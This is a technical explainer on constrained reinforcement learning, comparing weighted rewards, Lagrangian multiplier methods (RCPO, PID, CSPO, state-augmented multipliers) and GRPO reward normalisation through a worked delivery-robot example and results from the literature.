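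Szepesvári concedes that it can be hard to persuade people to accept random policies in applications such as driving, because they raise questions of accountability and explanation. But ruling them out makes it much harder to check whether a CMDP is feasible. A linear program can do this when random policies are allowed, but the check is NP-hard when policies must be deterministic, so no known algorithm does it quickly in all large cases.

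The proof he presents, which comes from Eugene Feinberg, turns a map of $N$ cities into a CMDP. The agent earns a reward of 1 each time it leaves its home city, and two constraints force its return to equal $1/(1-\gamma^N)$, the value of coming home every $N$ steps. A deterministic policy can achieve this return only by visiting every city once before coming home. Finding such a tour is a famously hard problem.

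With $K$ constraints, however, some optimal policy randomises in at most $K$ states. In a large environment, a deterministic policy might perform almost as well, and the tie would then hardly matter. But the loss can be large if the robot picks its route in the one state where the policy randomises.

### Rewards written from scratch

A designer can write a new reward instead of combining the given task reward and costs. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single reward, and it doesn't restrict what that reward can be. Giving the robot one point for Middle and nothing for the other routes makes Middle the best choice. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that for any deterministic policy whose choices depend only on the current state, some reward makes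 that policy optimal. But writing a reward this way requires knowing the right policy beforehand.

Even this doesn't work for the equal mix of Short and Long. A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action, so its expected return is linear in the occupancy measure whatever its values are. It therefore can't make a random policy better than every deterministic one.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). For each kind, the paper proves that there is at least one environment and task that no Markov reward can express. The proofs assume a finite environment, deterministic policies, a given discount factor, and a comparison by return from the start state.

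In one example, there are two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it takes different actions in the two states. If the actions don't affect where the agent goes next, a policy's return is a sum of one term per state. The two acceptable policies together use the same four terms as the two unacceptable ones, so both pairs have the same total return. If both acceptable policies have the highest possible return, the unacceptable ones must have it too. A more natural example is a robot on a grid that may travel in any direction as long as it never turns.

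The theorem proves only that some tasks have no suitable reward. Abel and colleagues also drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested in very small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. But random sets of policies represent safety requirements poorly, so the proportion without a suitable reward is weak evidence of how often the problem arises in practice.

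Skalse and Abate study a case closer to safety constraints. They start with several rewards and a rule that ranks all policies, including stochastic ones, by their expected returns on those rewards. They ask whether a single Markov reward can give the same ranking in the same environment with the same discount factor. They prove that if any such reward exists, a weighted sum of the original rewards also works. A reward written from scratch therefore has no advantage over a weighted sum if it must reproduce the whole ranking.

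The proof relies on occupancy measures. Two policies with the same expected returns on all the original rewards must tie in the ranking, so they must also tie under the single reward. A linear function that ties whenever several other linear functions all tie is a weighted sum of them, apart from a constant. (The printed proof uses a lemma that the set of occupancy measures is open, which can't hold for a set that includes its edges. The argument needs only a point away from the edges, and there always is one.)

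One rule for combining a task reward with a single constraint reward ranks every policy that meets the constraint's threshold above every policy that doesn't. It ranks the feasible policies by task reward and the infeasible ones by how close they come to the threshold. A Markov reward can give this ranking only in a few degenerate cases, where no policy gets past the threshold, every policy meets it, or both rewards rank the policies identically.

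If only the collision limit counts, the delivery robot's best policy is to take Short on 50% of days and Long on the rest. A policy that takes Short on 51% of days exceeds the limit and ranks below always taking Long. A weighted sum can't produce this sudden drop, because taking Short on one more percent of days changes the score by only a hundredth of the difference between Short and Long.

Skalse and Abate require a full ranking of policies because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also order imperfect ones correctly. This standard is strict, since an engineer can accept a reward that misorders two policies if both would fail the final test anyway. Shuwa Miura used a more lenient standard, which only requires acceptable policies to be separated from unacceptable ones. According to Skalse and Abate, he proved that CMDPs can still express strictly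 more of these divisions than Markov rewards can.

### The axioms behind the reward hypothesis

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from a person's preferences between probability distributions over finite histories of what the agent observed and did. They prove that a Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, reproduces these preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms.

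- Completeness: the person can compare any two distributions, and may be indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mix of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal $\gamma$-indifference: placing the same event before two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor $\gamma$ that depends only on that event.

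The reward in the theorem needn't be a combination of any given task reward and costs. Bowling and colleagues also provide an efficient algorithm that constructs this reward and the discount factor from preferences that satisfy the axioms.

CMDPs can violate independence and continuity, as Bowling and colleagues point out. In their continuity example, as printed, the same history is feasible in one place and infeasible in another, but the delivery routes also violate both axioms. Middle is better than Short because Short breaks the collision limit. If each is mixed equally with Long, both mixtures are feasible, but the one with Middle has a reward of 6.5 and the one with Short has a reward of 8. The mixture with Short is therefore better, which violates independence.

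The equal mix of Short and Long is preferred to Middle, and Middle is preferred to Short. Continuity therefore requires some blend of the equal mix and Short to be exactly as good as Middle. No blend is, because the equal mix alone is better than Middle, and adding any amount of Short to it breaks the collision limit and makes it worse than Middle.

### Rewards that change during training

The same geometry applies to convex MDPs, a wider family of problems in which the aim is to minimise a convex (bowl-shaped) function $f$ of the occupancy measure. If $f$ is linear, the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning. If $f$ is linear where the safety limits are met and infinite elsewhere, it is a CMDP. The family also includes exploration, where the agent should spread its time as evenly as possible over all states. The minimum of $f$ can lie well inside the achievable set, and no fixed Markov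 reward can make a point there the only optimum.

A changing reward can get round this. A well-behaved convex function is the highest of a family of linear ones:

$$f(\nu)=\max_{\lambda}\left\{\sum_{s,a}\lambda(s,a)\,\nu(s,a)-f^*(\lambda)\right\}$$

Here $\lambda$ assigns a cost to each state and action, and $f^*(\lambda)$ doesn't depend on the policy, so finding the best policy for any fixed $\lambda$ is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The full problem is a game in which one player improves the policy and the other keeps changing the costs.

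Szepesvári draws a similar conclusion for CMDPs. No fixed combination of rewards is enough in general, but he argues that gradient methods for single rewards can solve the problem if the algorithm keeps re-optimising the weights. At the time, he had simulated a simple case but had no complete proof. The policy learns from one number at a time, but the algorithm must measure each cost separately to adjust the weights, so his argument supports single-reward training methods more than composite rewards.

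### Rewards that depend on history

A reward can also depend on what happened earlier. Bowling and colleagues show that the first four axioms are enough if the reward for each event is the resulting change in the value of the whole history. For the delivery robot, the designer could give one point each day that it switches from Short to Long or back. The best policy is then to alternate, starting with either route, and its averages match those of the equal mix without any randomness. The robot must remember yesterday's route, and the designer again has to know beforehand which policy the robot should learn.

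The expected value of a history-dependent reward is still linear in the probabilities of the histories, so preferences based on it always satisfy the independence axiom, which the CMDP ranking of the routes violates. A history-dependent reward can therefore make one chosen policy optimal, or enforce a limit on the cost of each episode as Jiang and colleagues did, but it can't reproduce the ranking that comes from a threshold on an average.

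### Whether real purposes have hard thresholds

Bowling and colleagues take the clash with the axioms to mean that constrained objectives don't always fit their notion of a goal. On this view, a goal has no hard thresholds. If the robot's owner would accept one more collision every thousand days in return for enough extra deliveries, the limit of 0.05 is a convenient stand-in for a trade-off that a weight could express directly.

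A company may be fined for exceeding a limit imposed by a regulator, however valuable its deliveries were. The regulator can't observe an expected cost, so it has to base the fine on a count, such as more than 18 collisions in a year of daily trips. Such a fine is an ordinary reward on a year-long history and breaks none of the first four axioms.

The view is hard to refute as an account of what people ultimately want, but it's less useful to an engineer. The engineer has a threshold to meet rather than a trade-off to make, and an agent would learn very slowly from a reward that arrives once a year.

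Another option is to keep independence and give up continuity, as Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) do in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, building on a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner. Without continuity, preferences correspond to a list of numbers compared in order, where the second matters only if the first is equal. Their "Safety First" axiom makes any chance of a critically unsafe outcome, however small, worse than any safe alternative. The first number then measures safety, and the second measures task performance. They also find that optimal policies keep many convenient properties of the single-reward case that they lose in CMDPs.

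No single reward reproduces this ranking either. But in a given finite environment, a single reward with a large enough penalty leads to the same best policy. If collisions are the unsafe outcome, the robot should always take Long, and any collision weight above 40 makes that the best policy.

### When weights exist but are hard to find

When an agent keeps missing its target, an engineer can't easily tell whether no suitable weights exist or the search has missed them. In the delivery example, Middle beats Short only if the collision weight is above $60+2w_2$, where $w_2$ is the disturbance weight, and beats Long only if the collision weight is below $20+2w_2$. The first bound is always higher than the second, so no pair of weights makes Middle beat both.

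A small change in the task turns this into a search problem. The table shows what happens if only Middle's task reward increases, with the disturbance weight at zero.

| Task reward of Middle | Collision weights at which Middle wins |
|---|---|
| 7 | none |
| 8 | none, but all three routes tie at 40 |
| 8.1 | between 38 and 42 |
| 8.5 | between 30 and 50 |
| 9 | between 20 and 60 |

An engineer who tries weights of 1, 10 and 100 would miss every one of these ranges and might wrongly conclude that no weight works. In Ramirez and colleagues' experiments, no weight solves the cosine problem, but a suitable weight existed for the digit classifier and took seven training runs to find.

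Abel and colleagues provide a general test for whether a task has a suitable reward in a small environment whose workings are fully known. Their algorithm compares the acceptable policies with those that differ from one of them by a single action, writes the comparisons as a linear program, and either returns a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It runs in polynomial time if the reward can take any numerical value. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. An engineer who trains a robot in many variants of a simulator could therefore find that no single reward works across them, even if each variant is easy to handle separately.

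An engineer can still use the argument that ruled out Middle when the environment is large or unknown. If a mix of two policies from earlier training runs has the same costs as the target policy and a higher task reward, no weights will select the target. The engineer could then use the mix by having the robot choose one of the two policies at random before each trip, although Szepesvári doubts that many users would be happy with this.

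## Learning the weights from constraint errors

When an engineer tunes a fixed weight by hand and the trained robot collides too often, the engineer raises the collision weight and trains the robot again. A learning algorithm with multipliers applies the same rule within a single training run, measuring each cost and adjusting its weight according to the constraint error.

### The Lagrangian

The rule comes from a function that combines the task reward with the constraint errors:

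$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_k\left(J_{c_k}(\pi)-d_k\right),\qquad \lambda_k\ge 0$$

This is the Lagrangian, and $\lambda_k$ is the multiplier for constraint $k$. Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks the multipliers to minimise $\mathcal{L}$. If the policy breaks a threshold, the opponent can lower $\mathcal{L}$ without limit by raising that constraint's multiplier. If the policy meets every threshold, the opponent can do no better than set all the multipliers to zero, which leaves $J_r(\pi)$. The best policy against this opponent is therefore the best feasible policy, so solving the CMDP means finding the policy that maximises the minimum of $\mathcal{L}$ over the multipliers.

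Training methods reverse the order and look for the multipliers that make the highest achievable $\mathcal{L}$ as low as possible. For fixed multipliers, the thresholds only add a constant, so finding the best policy is ordinary reinforcement learning on the composite reward $r-\sum_k\lambda_kc_k$. For a fixed policy, the slope of $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to $\lambda_k$ is minus the constraint error, so moving downhill means raising the multiplier when the error is positive. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy on the current weighted sum and updating every multiplier by

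$$\lambda_k\leftarrow\max\left\{0,\;\lambda_k+\eta\left(J_{c_k}(\pi)-d_k\right)\right\}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. (Some methods, such as *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), use multipliers that differ by state.)

### The delivery robot with multipliers

Suppose the delivery robot starts with both multipliers at zero and a step size of 300. In each round, it finds the best route for the current multipliers, drives it often enough to measure the average costs, and then updates the multipliers.

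| Round | Collision multiplier | Disturbance multiplier | Short | Middle | Long | Route taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 7 | 6 | Short |
| 2 | 15 | 0 | 8.5 | 6.25 | 6 | Short |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 7 | 5.5 | 6 | Short |
| 4 | 45 | 0 | 5.5 | 4.75 | 6 | Long |
| 5 | 30 | 15 | 7 | 4 | 3 | Short |
| 6 | 45 | 0 | 5.5 | 4.75 | 6 | Long |

Short has a collision error of +0.05, so each round on Short raises the collision multiplier by $300\times0.05=15$. Its disturbance error of −0.15 would lower the disturbance multiplier by 45, but that multiplier can't go below zero. Without this floor, it would be −45 after the first round, and the robot would earn points for disturbing people. Long has a collision error of −0.05 and a disturbance error of +0.05, so each round on Long lowers the collision multiplier by 15 and raises the disturbance multiplier by 15. From round 4 on, the robot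 alternates between Long and Short indefinitely.

Over this cycle, the reward averages 8, the collision cost 0.05 and the disturbance cost 0.10. These averages match those of the best feasible policy, an equal mix of Short and Long, but no single round produces that policy. If an engineer stops training and installs the current policy, the robot will either always take Short or always take Long, and each of these breaks a limit.

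The average is right because the multiplier accumulates the constraint errors. Each update raises $\lambda_k$ by at least $\eta$ times the constraint error, so if the multiplier starts at zero, the sum of all past errors is at most $\lambda_k/\eta$. The collision multiplier never exceeds 45, so the total excess never exceeds $45/300=0.15$. Over 100 rounds, the average excess is therefore at most 0.0015 per round.

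### An early version for deep reinforcement learning

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (RCPO; Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) applies this scheme to actor-critic training, in which a critic guides the policy's updates. RCPO trains one policy and one critic on the reward $r-\lambda c$, and uses the separate cost only to update the multiplier $\lambda$. The critic learns fastest and the multiplier slowest, so that the policy has almost settled before the multiplier moves much.

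Tessler and colleagues prove that training converges to a feasible policy, provided that reducing the cost step by step can't get stuck above the threshold. They don't claim it is the best feasible policy.

They tested the method on six simulated robots whose average motor torque had to stay below 25%, and compared it with four fixed weights. Each cell below gives the torque, then the reward.

| Robot | Weight 0 | Weight 0.00001 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 100 | RCPO |
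|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 37.4%, 65 | 32.8%, 17 | 2.4%, 12 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Walker | 24.6%, 3364 | 28.4%, 3199 | 13.6%, 824 | 17.8%, 266 | 25.2%, 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2611 | 31.4%, 1768 | 15.7%, 866 | 14.3%, 329 | 26.0%, 1139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.1%, 617 | 28.5%, 1152 | 30.5%, 119 | 24.3%, 606 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2990 | 40.8%, 2462 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 13.9%, −2.4 | 26.7%, 1547 |
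| Ant | 36.7%, 1313 | 35.9%, 1233 | 16.6%, 1012 | 16.7%, 957 | 15.2%, 1032 |

On HalfCheetah, the fixed weights either left the torque far above the limit or stopped the robot from earning any reward. RCPO, which learns its multiplier, ended near the limit with about half the unpenalised reward. On Humanoid, only RCPO met the limit.

RCPO ended slightly over the limit on three of the six robots in the table. On Walker, the agent with no penalty met the limit and earned more than five times as much reward as RCPO. The grid of fixed weights also has nothing between 0.00001 and 0.1, and a good weight for HalfCheetah may well lie in that gap.

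### Why multipliers overshoot

The multiplier grows while the cost is above its threshold, so it peaks when the cost returns to the threshold. By then the multiplier is too high, and the cost keeps falling. The multiplier then shrinks until the cost rises past the threshold again.

Suppose that the delivery robot shifts gradually between routes instead of retraining fully in each round. Let $p$ be its probability of taking Short, with Long as the only alternative, and ignore disturbance. Short's score exceeds Long's by $4-0.1\lambda$, so let $p$ change at a rate proportional to that difference:

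$$\dot p=\kappa\,(4-0.1\lambda),\qquad \dot\lambda=\eta\,(0.1p-0.05)$$

The dots stand for rates of change, and $\kappa$ sets how fast the policy learns. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

$$\ddot p=-0.01\,\kappa\eta\,(p-0.5)$$

This is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction. The probability swings around 0.5, the correct value, and never settles there.

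Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised the usual multiplier update as what control engineers call integral control, in which the correction depends on the accumulated error. Engineers commonly add a proportional term, which responds to the current error, and a derivative term, which responds to its rate of change. The three together are PID control. If $e_n$ is the constraint error at update $n$ and $J_n$ the measured cost, the multiplier becomes

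$$\lambda_n=\max\left\{0,\;K_Pe_n+K_IE_n+K_D\max(0,J_n-J_{n-1})\right\}$$

with the running total $E_n=\max(0,E_{n-1}+e_n)$. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives back the ordinary multiplier, with $K_I$ as its step size.

In the spring equation, the proportional term adds $-0.01\,\kappa K_P\,\dot p$ to the right-hand side. This acts as friction, so the swings die out and $p$ settles at $0.5$. The derivative term acts only when the cost is rising, so it can raise the multiplier before the cost reaches the threshold. The integral term is still necessary because the other two vanish once the cost stays at the threshold, where the robot still needs a multiplier of 40.

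Stooke and colleagues tested this with PPO in Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots cross an arena full of hazards. With the ordinary multiplier, they saw oscillation or overshoot that settled slowly in most environments. For a walking robot with twelve joints that had to press buttons, adding a proportional term damped the oscillations at all four cost limits they tried, from 50 to 200, and kept the reward high. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

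*Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a rival safety method, found no significant difference between PID control and ordinary multipliers, even after a lot of tuning. On a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, the mean cost during training was 13.7 with PID control, 16.7 with an ordinary multiplier and 19.9 with no safety method. But the 99th percentile of the cost was higher with PID control, at 83 against 64. These experiments used TRPO instead of PPO, so they don't directly contradict the earlier results, but they suggest that the benefit of PID control depends on the algorithm, the task or the tuning.

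Two 2026 papers try other ways to steady the multiplier. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* estimates the combined effect of unknown influences on the cost and compensates for it. The ordinary and PID updates are special cases of its formula. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* adds a quadratic term so that the multiplier responds continuously to the cost. Without this term, the Lagrangian is linear in the multiplier when the policy is fixed, so solving exactly for the best multiplier at each round would make it jump between zero and its maximum allowed value whenever the cost crossed its threshold.

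### Choosing a step size instead of a weight

Multipliers replace the choice of weights with the choice of a step size, which is a different tuning problem. In the route example, step sizes of 30, 300 and 3,000 all lead the robot to the same alternation between Long and Short, with the same averages. The step size changes only the start of training, when the robot takes Short for 27 rounds, three rounds or one round, respectively, before it first tries Long. If the same three numbers were used as fixed collision weights, with no weight on disturbance, each would make the robot break a limit.

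A weight determines which policy is best, while a step size determines how fast the algorithm corrects its errors. Doubling the task reward makes a fixed collision weight of 41 too low, but a robot with a multiplier still corrects itself, only later. With a step size of 300, it takes Short for six rounds instead of three and then settles into the usual alternation.

The step size still matters, especially if the robot has real collisions while it learns. With a step size of 30, it collides at twice the permitted rate for all of those 27 rounds. A large step size is risky when the measured costs are noisy. With a step size of 300, an update after a single trip would add 285 to the multiplier if the robot collided and subtract 15 if it didn't.

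Stooke and colleagues ran into both problems. When they raised the step size of the ordinary multiplier, the oscillations became smaller and faster and eventually disappeared, but the reward fell too. In one comparison, a step size of 0.1 made the multiplier swing between extremes. On a walking task with a cost limit of 50, adding a proportional term removed most of the oscillation at step sizes above 0.0001, and the reward stayed fairly high up to 0.1. The usable step sizes therefore span a factor of about 1,000, which makes a workable value far easier to find than in the narrow bands of weights in the earlier sweeps.

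They also found that multiplying the rewards by 10 had the same effect on training as dividing all the controller settings by 10. So a suitable step size also depends on the scale of the reward, although a poor choice mostly makes training slower and less stable.

*CSPO* varied the multiplier's starting value and step size for its own method and for PPO with an ordinary multiplier. Its own method reached similar final results with starting values from 0.001 to 0.05, but at 0.1 the agent was too cautious to use its full cost allowance. PPO with an ordinary multiplier was much more sensitive to both settings. High starting values often made it overly cautious, low ones could lead to long periods of constraint violation, and its costs varied more as the step size changed. The paper reports these results only as learning curves, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

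### Correcting the policy before the multiplier catches up

*CSPO* also tries to fix the delay itself by adding a correction as soon as the cost exceeds its threshold, without waiting for the multiplier to grow.

To size the correction, it estimates how far the policy's parameters would have to move to reach the threshold. If $g$ is the constraint error and $\nabla g$ its gradient, the shortest such move has length about $g/\lVert\nabla g\rVert$. The training update therefore uses the effective multiplier

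$$\lambda+\alpha\,\frac{\max(0,g)}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2}$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the violation that the correction aims to remove in one update. Suppose $g=0.05$. If the gradient has length 2, the extra term is $0.0125\alpha$, and if it has length 0.5, the term is $0.2\alpha$, which is 16 times as large. A cost that barely responds to changes in the parameters needs a stronger push, while a cost that responds sharply would overshoot under the same push. The extra term is zero for a feasible policy, so it doesn't alter which policies solve the original problem.

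The tests covered nine simulated tasks, four in navigation and five in locomotion, with a cost limit of 25 and five runs each. The main measure of recovery was the average number of training epochs from the start of a violation until the cost was back within the limit. Compared with PPO and an ordinary multiplier, *CSPO* recovered faster on all nine tasks, for example in 3.1 epochs instead of 7.1 when a simple robot had to reach a goal, and in 5.2 instead of 14.0 for a four-legged robot. On all four navigation tasks, it earned the highest reward of the methods that stayed within the limit. On HalfCheetah, it earned about 2,008, while FOCOPS, an older method, earned 2,871 and also met the limit.

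In the same experiments, PID control recovered faster than the ordinary multiplier on seven of the nine tasks but also had more violations on seven. Its reward was much higher on two locomotion tasks and far lower on the navigation tasks. In the simple goal task, for example, it earned 6.4, compared with 21.8 for the ordinary multiplier. PID control has three settings to tune, and a poor choice could explain much of its weaker results.

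The comparison may favour the new method somewhat, because its designers chose $\alpha$ separately for navigation and locomotion, while the ordinary multiplier had the same starting value and step size in every test. More importantly for this report, every test had only one constraint. The formula extends to more constraints by giving each its own correction, but the experiments don't show what happens when two corrections conflict.

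### What a zero duality gap promises

Multiplier methods reverse the order of the maximum and the minimum in the Lagrangian, and in general this can change the answer. For any multipliers, let

$$D(\lambda)=\max_\pi\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)$$

This dual function is never lower than the best feasible reward, because a feasible policy's Lagrangian is at least its task reward. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest value of $D$ and the best feasible reward.

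For the delivery robot with the disturbance multiplier at zero, $D$ is 10 at a collision multiplier of 0, 9 at 20, 8 at 40 and 9 at 60. The lowest value, 8, equals the reward of the equal mix of Short and Long, so the gap is zero.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the duality gap is zero for CMDPs in general if the rewards and costs are bounded and some policy meets every threshold by some margin. The result is surprising at first because a zero gap usually follows from concavity, and the expected reward isn't a concave function of the policy.

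The proof uses the mixing argument from the previous section. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the best policies for two sets of thresholds gives a mixture that meets the thresholds halfway between the two sets and earns the average of the two rewards. The best reward at the halfway thresholds is therefore at least that average. This means that a graph of the best reward against the thresholds never falls below the straight line between any two of its points, which is enough to show that the gap is zero.

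Random policies are essential here. If the robot had to take the same route every day, the best feasible choice would be Middle, with a reward of 7. The lowest value of $D$ would still be 8, because one of the fixed routes always achieves the maximum in the definition of $D$, so the gap would be 1.

When the gap is zero, the best multipliers give the best feasible reward, but not necessarily a policy that earns it, as the tie between Short and Long at a collision weight of 40 showed. The best feasible policy is always among those that tie at the best multipliers, but if many tie, finding it can be as hard as the original problem.

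Paternain and colleagues also note that their theorem doesn't show how to solve the problem, because calculating $D$ requires finding the best policy for each set of multipliers. For neural networks, the gap is only nearly zero. If a network can copy any policy to within an error $\epsilon$ in each state, the resulting error in the occupancy measure is at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\epsilon$ when $\gamma=0.99$.

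The result can also fail when the designer doesn't know exactly how the environment behaves and wants a policy that holds up in the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which a transition probability may lie anywhere in a range. The duality gap in this example is positive, but it disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

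### The monitoring problem

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that knowing the best multipliers may reveal little about the best policy. In its example, an agent moves between three places, $R_0$, $R_1$ and $R_2$. From $R_0$ it must go to $R_1$ or $R_2$. From either of those it can stay or return to $R_0$. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of $R_1$ and $R_2$, and as much of the rest as possible in $R_0$.

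The best policy chooses between the two available moves with equal probability in every place. The agent then spends a third of its time in each place, which meets both requirements exactly and leaves the most time possible for $R_0$.

Apart from a constant, the weighted reward is 1 for a step in $R_0$, $\lambda_1$ for a step in $R_1$ and $\lambda_2$ for a step in $R_2$. If both multipliers are below 1, the best policy is to return to $R_0$ at every opportunity, which puts the agent there half the time. If $\lambda_1$ is above 1 and above $\lambda_2$, the best policy is to stay in $R_1$ forever, and likewise for $\lambda_2$ and $R_2$. All of these policies miss the target. The best value for both multipliers is 1, but then every step earns the same reward, so every policy is optimal and the agent gets no guidance.

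Ordinary multiplier training therefore never converges on this problem. The multiplier for $R_1$ rises while the agent spends too little time in $R_1$. Once the multiplier passes 1, the agent stays in $R_1$ until the multiplier has fallen again. The agent divides its time correctly over the whole run, but no single policy during the run does.

### Keeping the multipliers running after training

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use this switching to solve the problem. Their policy chooses an action from both the agent's state and the current multipliers. During training, the algorithm draws the multipliers at random rather than updating them from the constraint errors. Any standard method can then train the policy to maximise the weighted reward for whatever multipliers it receives.

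The updates begin when the agent goes into use. It starts with all multipliers at zero, acts for a fixed number of steps, measures how far it is from each requirement, adjusts the multipliers, and repeats. In the monitoring problem, $\lambda_1$ then records how much more time the agent needs to spend in $R_1$, so the multipliers serve as a memory. With this memory, the agent doesn't need to choose at random. It can repeat the circuit $R_0,R_1,R_1,R_0,R_2,R_2$ and spend exactly a third of its time in each place.

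Giving the policy the multipliers also speeds up the switch. In an experiment with ordinary multiplier training, $\lambda_1$ passed 1 at around run 382,000, but the policy didn't change until around run 390,000, because it had to relearn what to do. A policy that has already learned the right behaviour for every multiplier value can switch at once.

Their guarantee is that, with probability one, the agent's long-run averages meet every requirement, and that its expected long-run reward is at most $\eta B^2/2$ below the best possible, where $B$ is the largest possible constraint error at any step. With several constraints, the usual proof needs $B^2$ to be at least as large as the sum of their squared errors at any step. If the delivery robot's table gives the exact cost of every trip, the largest sum of squared errors is 0.025, for Short. The robot could then lose up to 3.75 points of reward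 with a step size of 300, and up to 0.375 with a step size of 30. The alternation in the worked run loses no reward, so the bound overstates the loss in that case.

The guarantee assumes that

- some policy meets every requirement with room to spare, since otherwise a multiplier can grow without limit;
- the constraint errors are bounded;
- the measurements in each period are correct on average, given the current multipliers;
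- the policy is optimal for every set of multipliers it receives.

The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy with a neural network, which has to learn a family of policies instead of one. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues tested a larger version in which an agent in a square had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. After a million training iterations, all 100 test runs met all four requirements. The test had no task reward, however, so it does not show how much reward is lost by using the method.

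The approach also requires the agent, once deployed, to keep measuring the quantities that its constraints limit. A delivery robot would need to detect its own collisions reliably, and it would alternate between a route with too many collisions and one with too much disturbance. Alternating may be acceptable for motor wear or energy use, where only the total matters, but it is harder to justify to the people on the route the robot is using that day.

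An alternative is to save the policies from training and pick one at random for each run. This is easy for the delivery robot, which needs only two. But storing thousands of neural networks is impractical, and averaging their parameters doesn't average their behaviour.

Some budgets have to hold in every run, not just on average. Jeong, Ko and Hong (2026), in *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?*, study a simulated mobile network in which each base station has an energy budget and each user has a limit on switches between stations. They compare multipliers, which are weights updated after each training episode, with weights updated at every time step. The per-step weights brought one version close to its final performance after a single training episode, while multipliers needed more training. Under tight budgets, the per-step weights did worse than multipliers because they grew too slowly to spread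 use of the budgets over the run, but rescaling them closed much of the gap. Neither method by itself guarantees that the budgets will hold, so Jeong and colleagues also block any action that would exceed one.

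## Combining signals before or after normalisation

A multiplier helps only if raising it makes training penalise violations of its constraint more strongly. But developers often train language models with GRPO, which rescales its scores at every update. This can weaken or strengthen the multiplier's effect, depending on whether the code combines the signals before or after rescaling.

### How GRPO computes an advantage

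In a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, an answer with reward $r_i$ has the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Subtracting the mean does the job of a critic, because the other answers show what the model typically scores on this prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation gives every group advantages of about the same size, whether its rewards differ by 0.01 or by 100. If all the answers score the same, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

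With a task reward and several costs, the code can sum first and normalise the total:

$$S_i=\lambda_r r_i-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_k c_{k,i},\qquad A_i=\frac{S_i-\bar S}{\sigma_S}$$

Here $\lambda_r$ is the weight on the task reward. Or the code can normalise each signal separately and then add them up:

$$Z_{r,i}=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r},\quad Z_{k,i}=\frac{c_{k,i}-\bar c_k}{\sigma_k},\qquad A_i=\lambda_r Z_{r,i}-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_k Z_{k,i}$$

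### What summing first leaves out

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, illustrate the difference with two answers and two rewards, each of which is either 0 or 1. (The worked figures in this section use the sample standard deviation, which divides by $G-1$.)

| Totals of the two answers | Advantages, summed first | Advantages, normalised separately |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
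| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −1.41 and +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |

When the code sums the rewards before normalising them, an answer that earns both rewards is reinforced no more strongly than an answer that earns one. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training image-captioning models, extends the argument to rewards that can take any value. After summing, answers with equal totals get equal advantages, however much their individual scores differ.

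That isn't always a defect, because two answers with equal totals are equally good if the weighted sum reflects the designer's real priorities. With only two answers, both methods also produce updates in the same direction in every row of the table, and only the size of the updates differs.

In larger groups, the two methods can rank answers differently. Suppose that answer 1 meets only the first of two requirements, answers 2 and 3 meet only the second, and answer 4 meets neither. The totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and summing before normalising gives advantages of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5. Normalising each reward before summing gives 0.63, 0.37, 0.37 and −1.37. Answer 1 ranks highest because it met the requirement that fewer answers met, although the two requirements have the same weight.

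Separate normalisation doesn't break every tie. If three answers have rewards of 1, 1, 0 on one signal and 0, 0, 1 on the other, the two normalised signals are exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel and all three advantages are zero. Liu and colleagues mention this case but claim that it gives non-zero advantages.

### The signal that varies most

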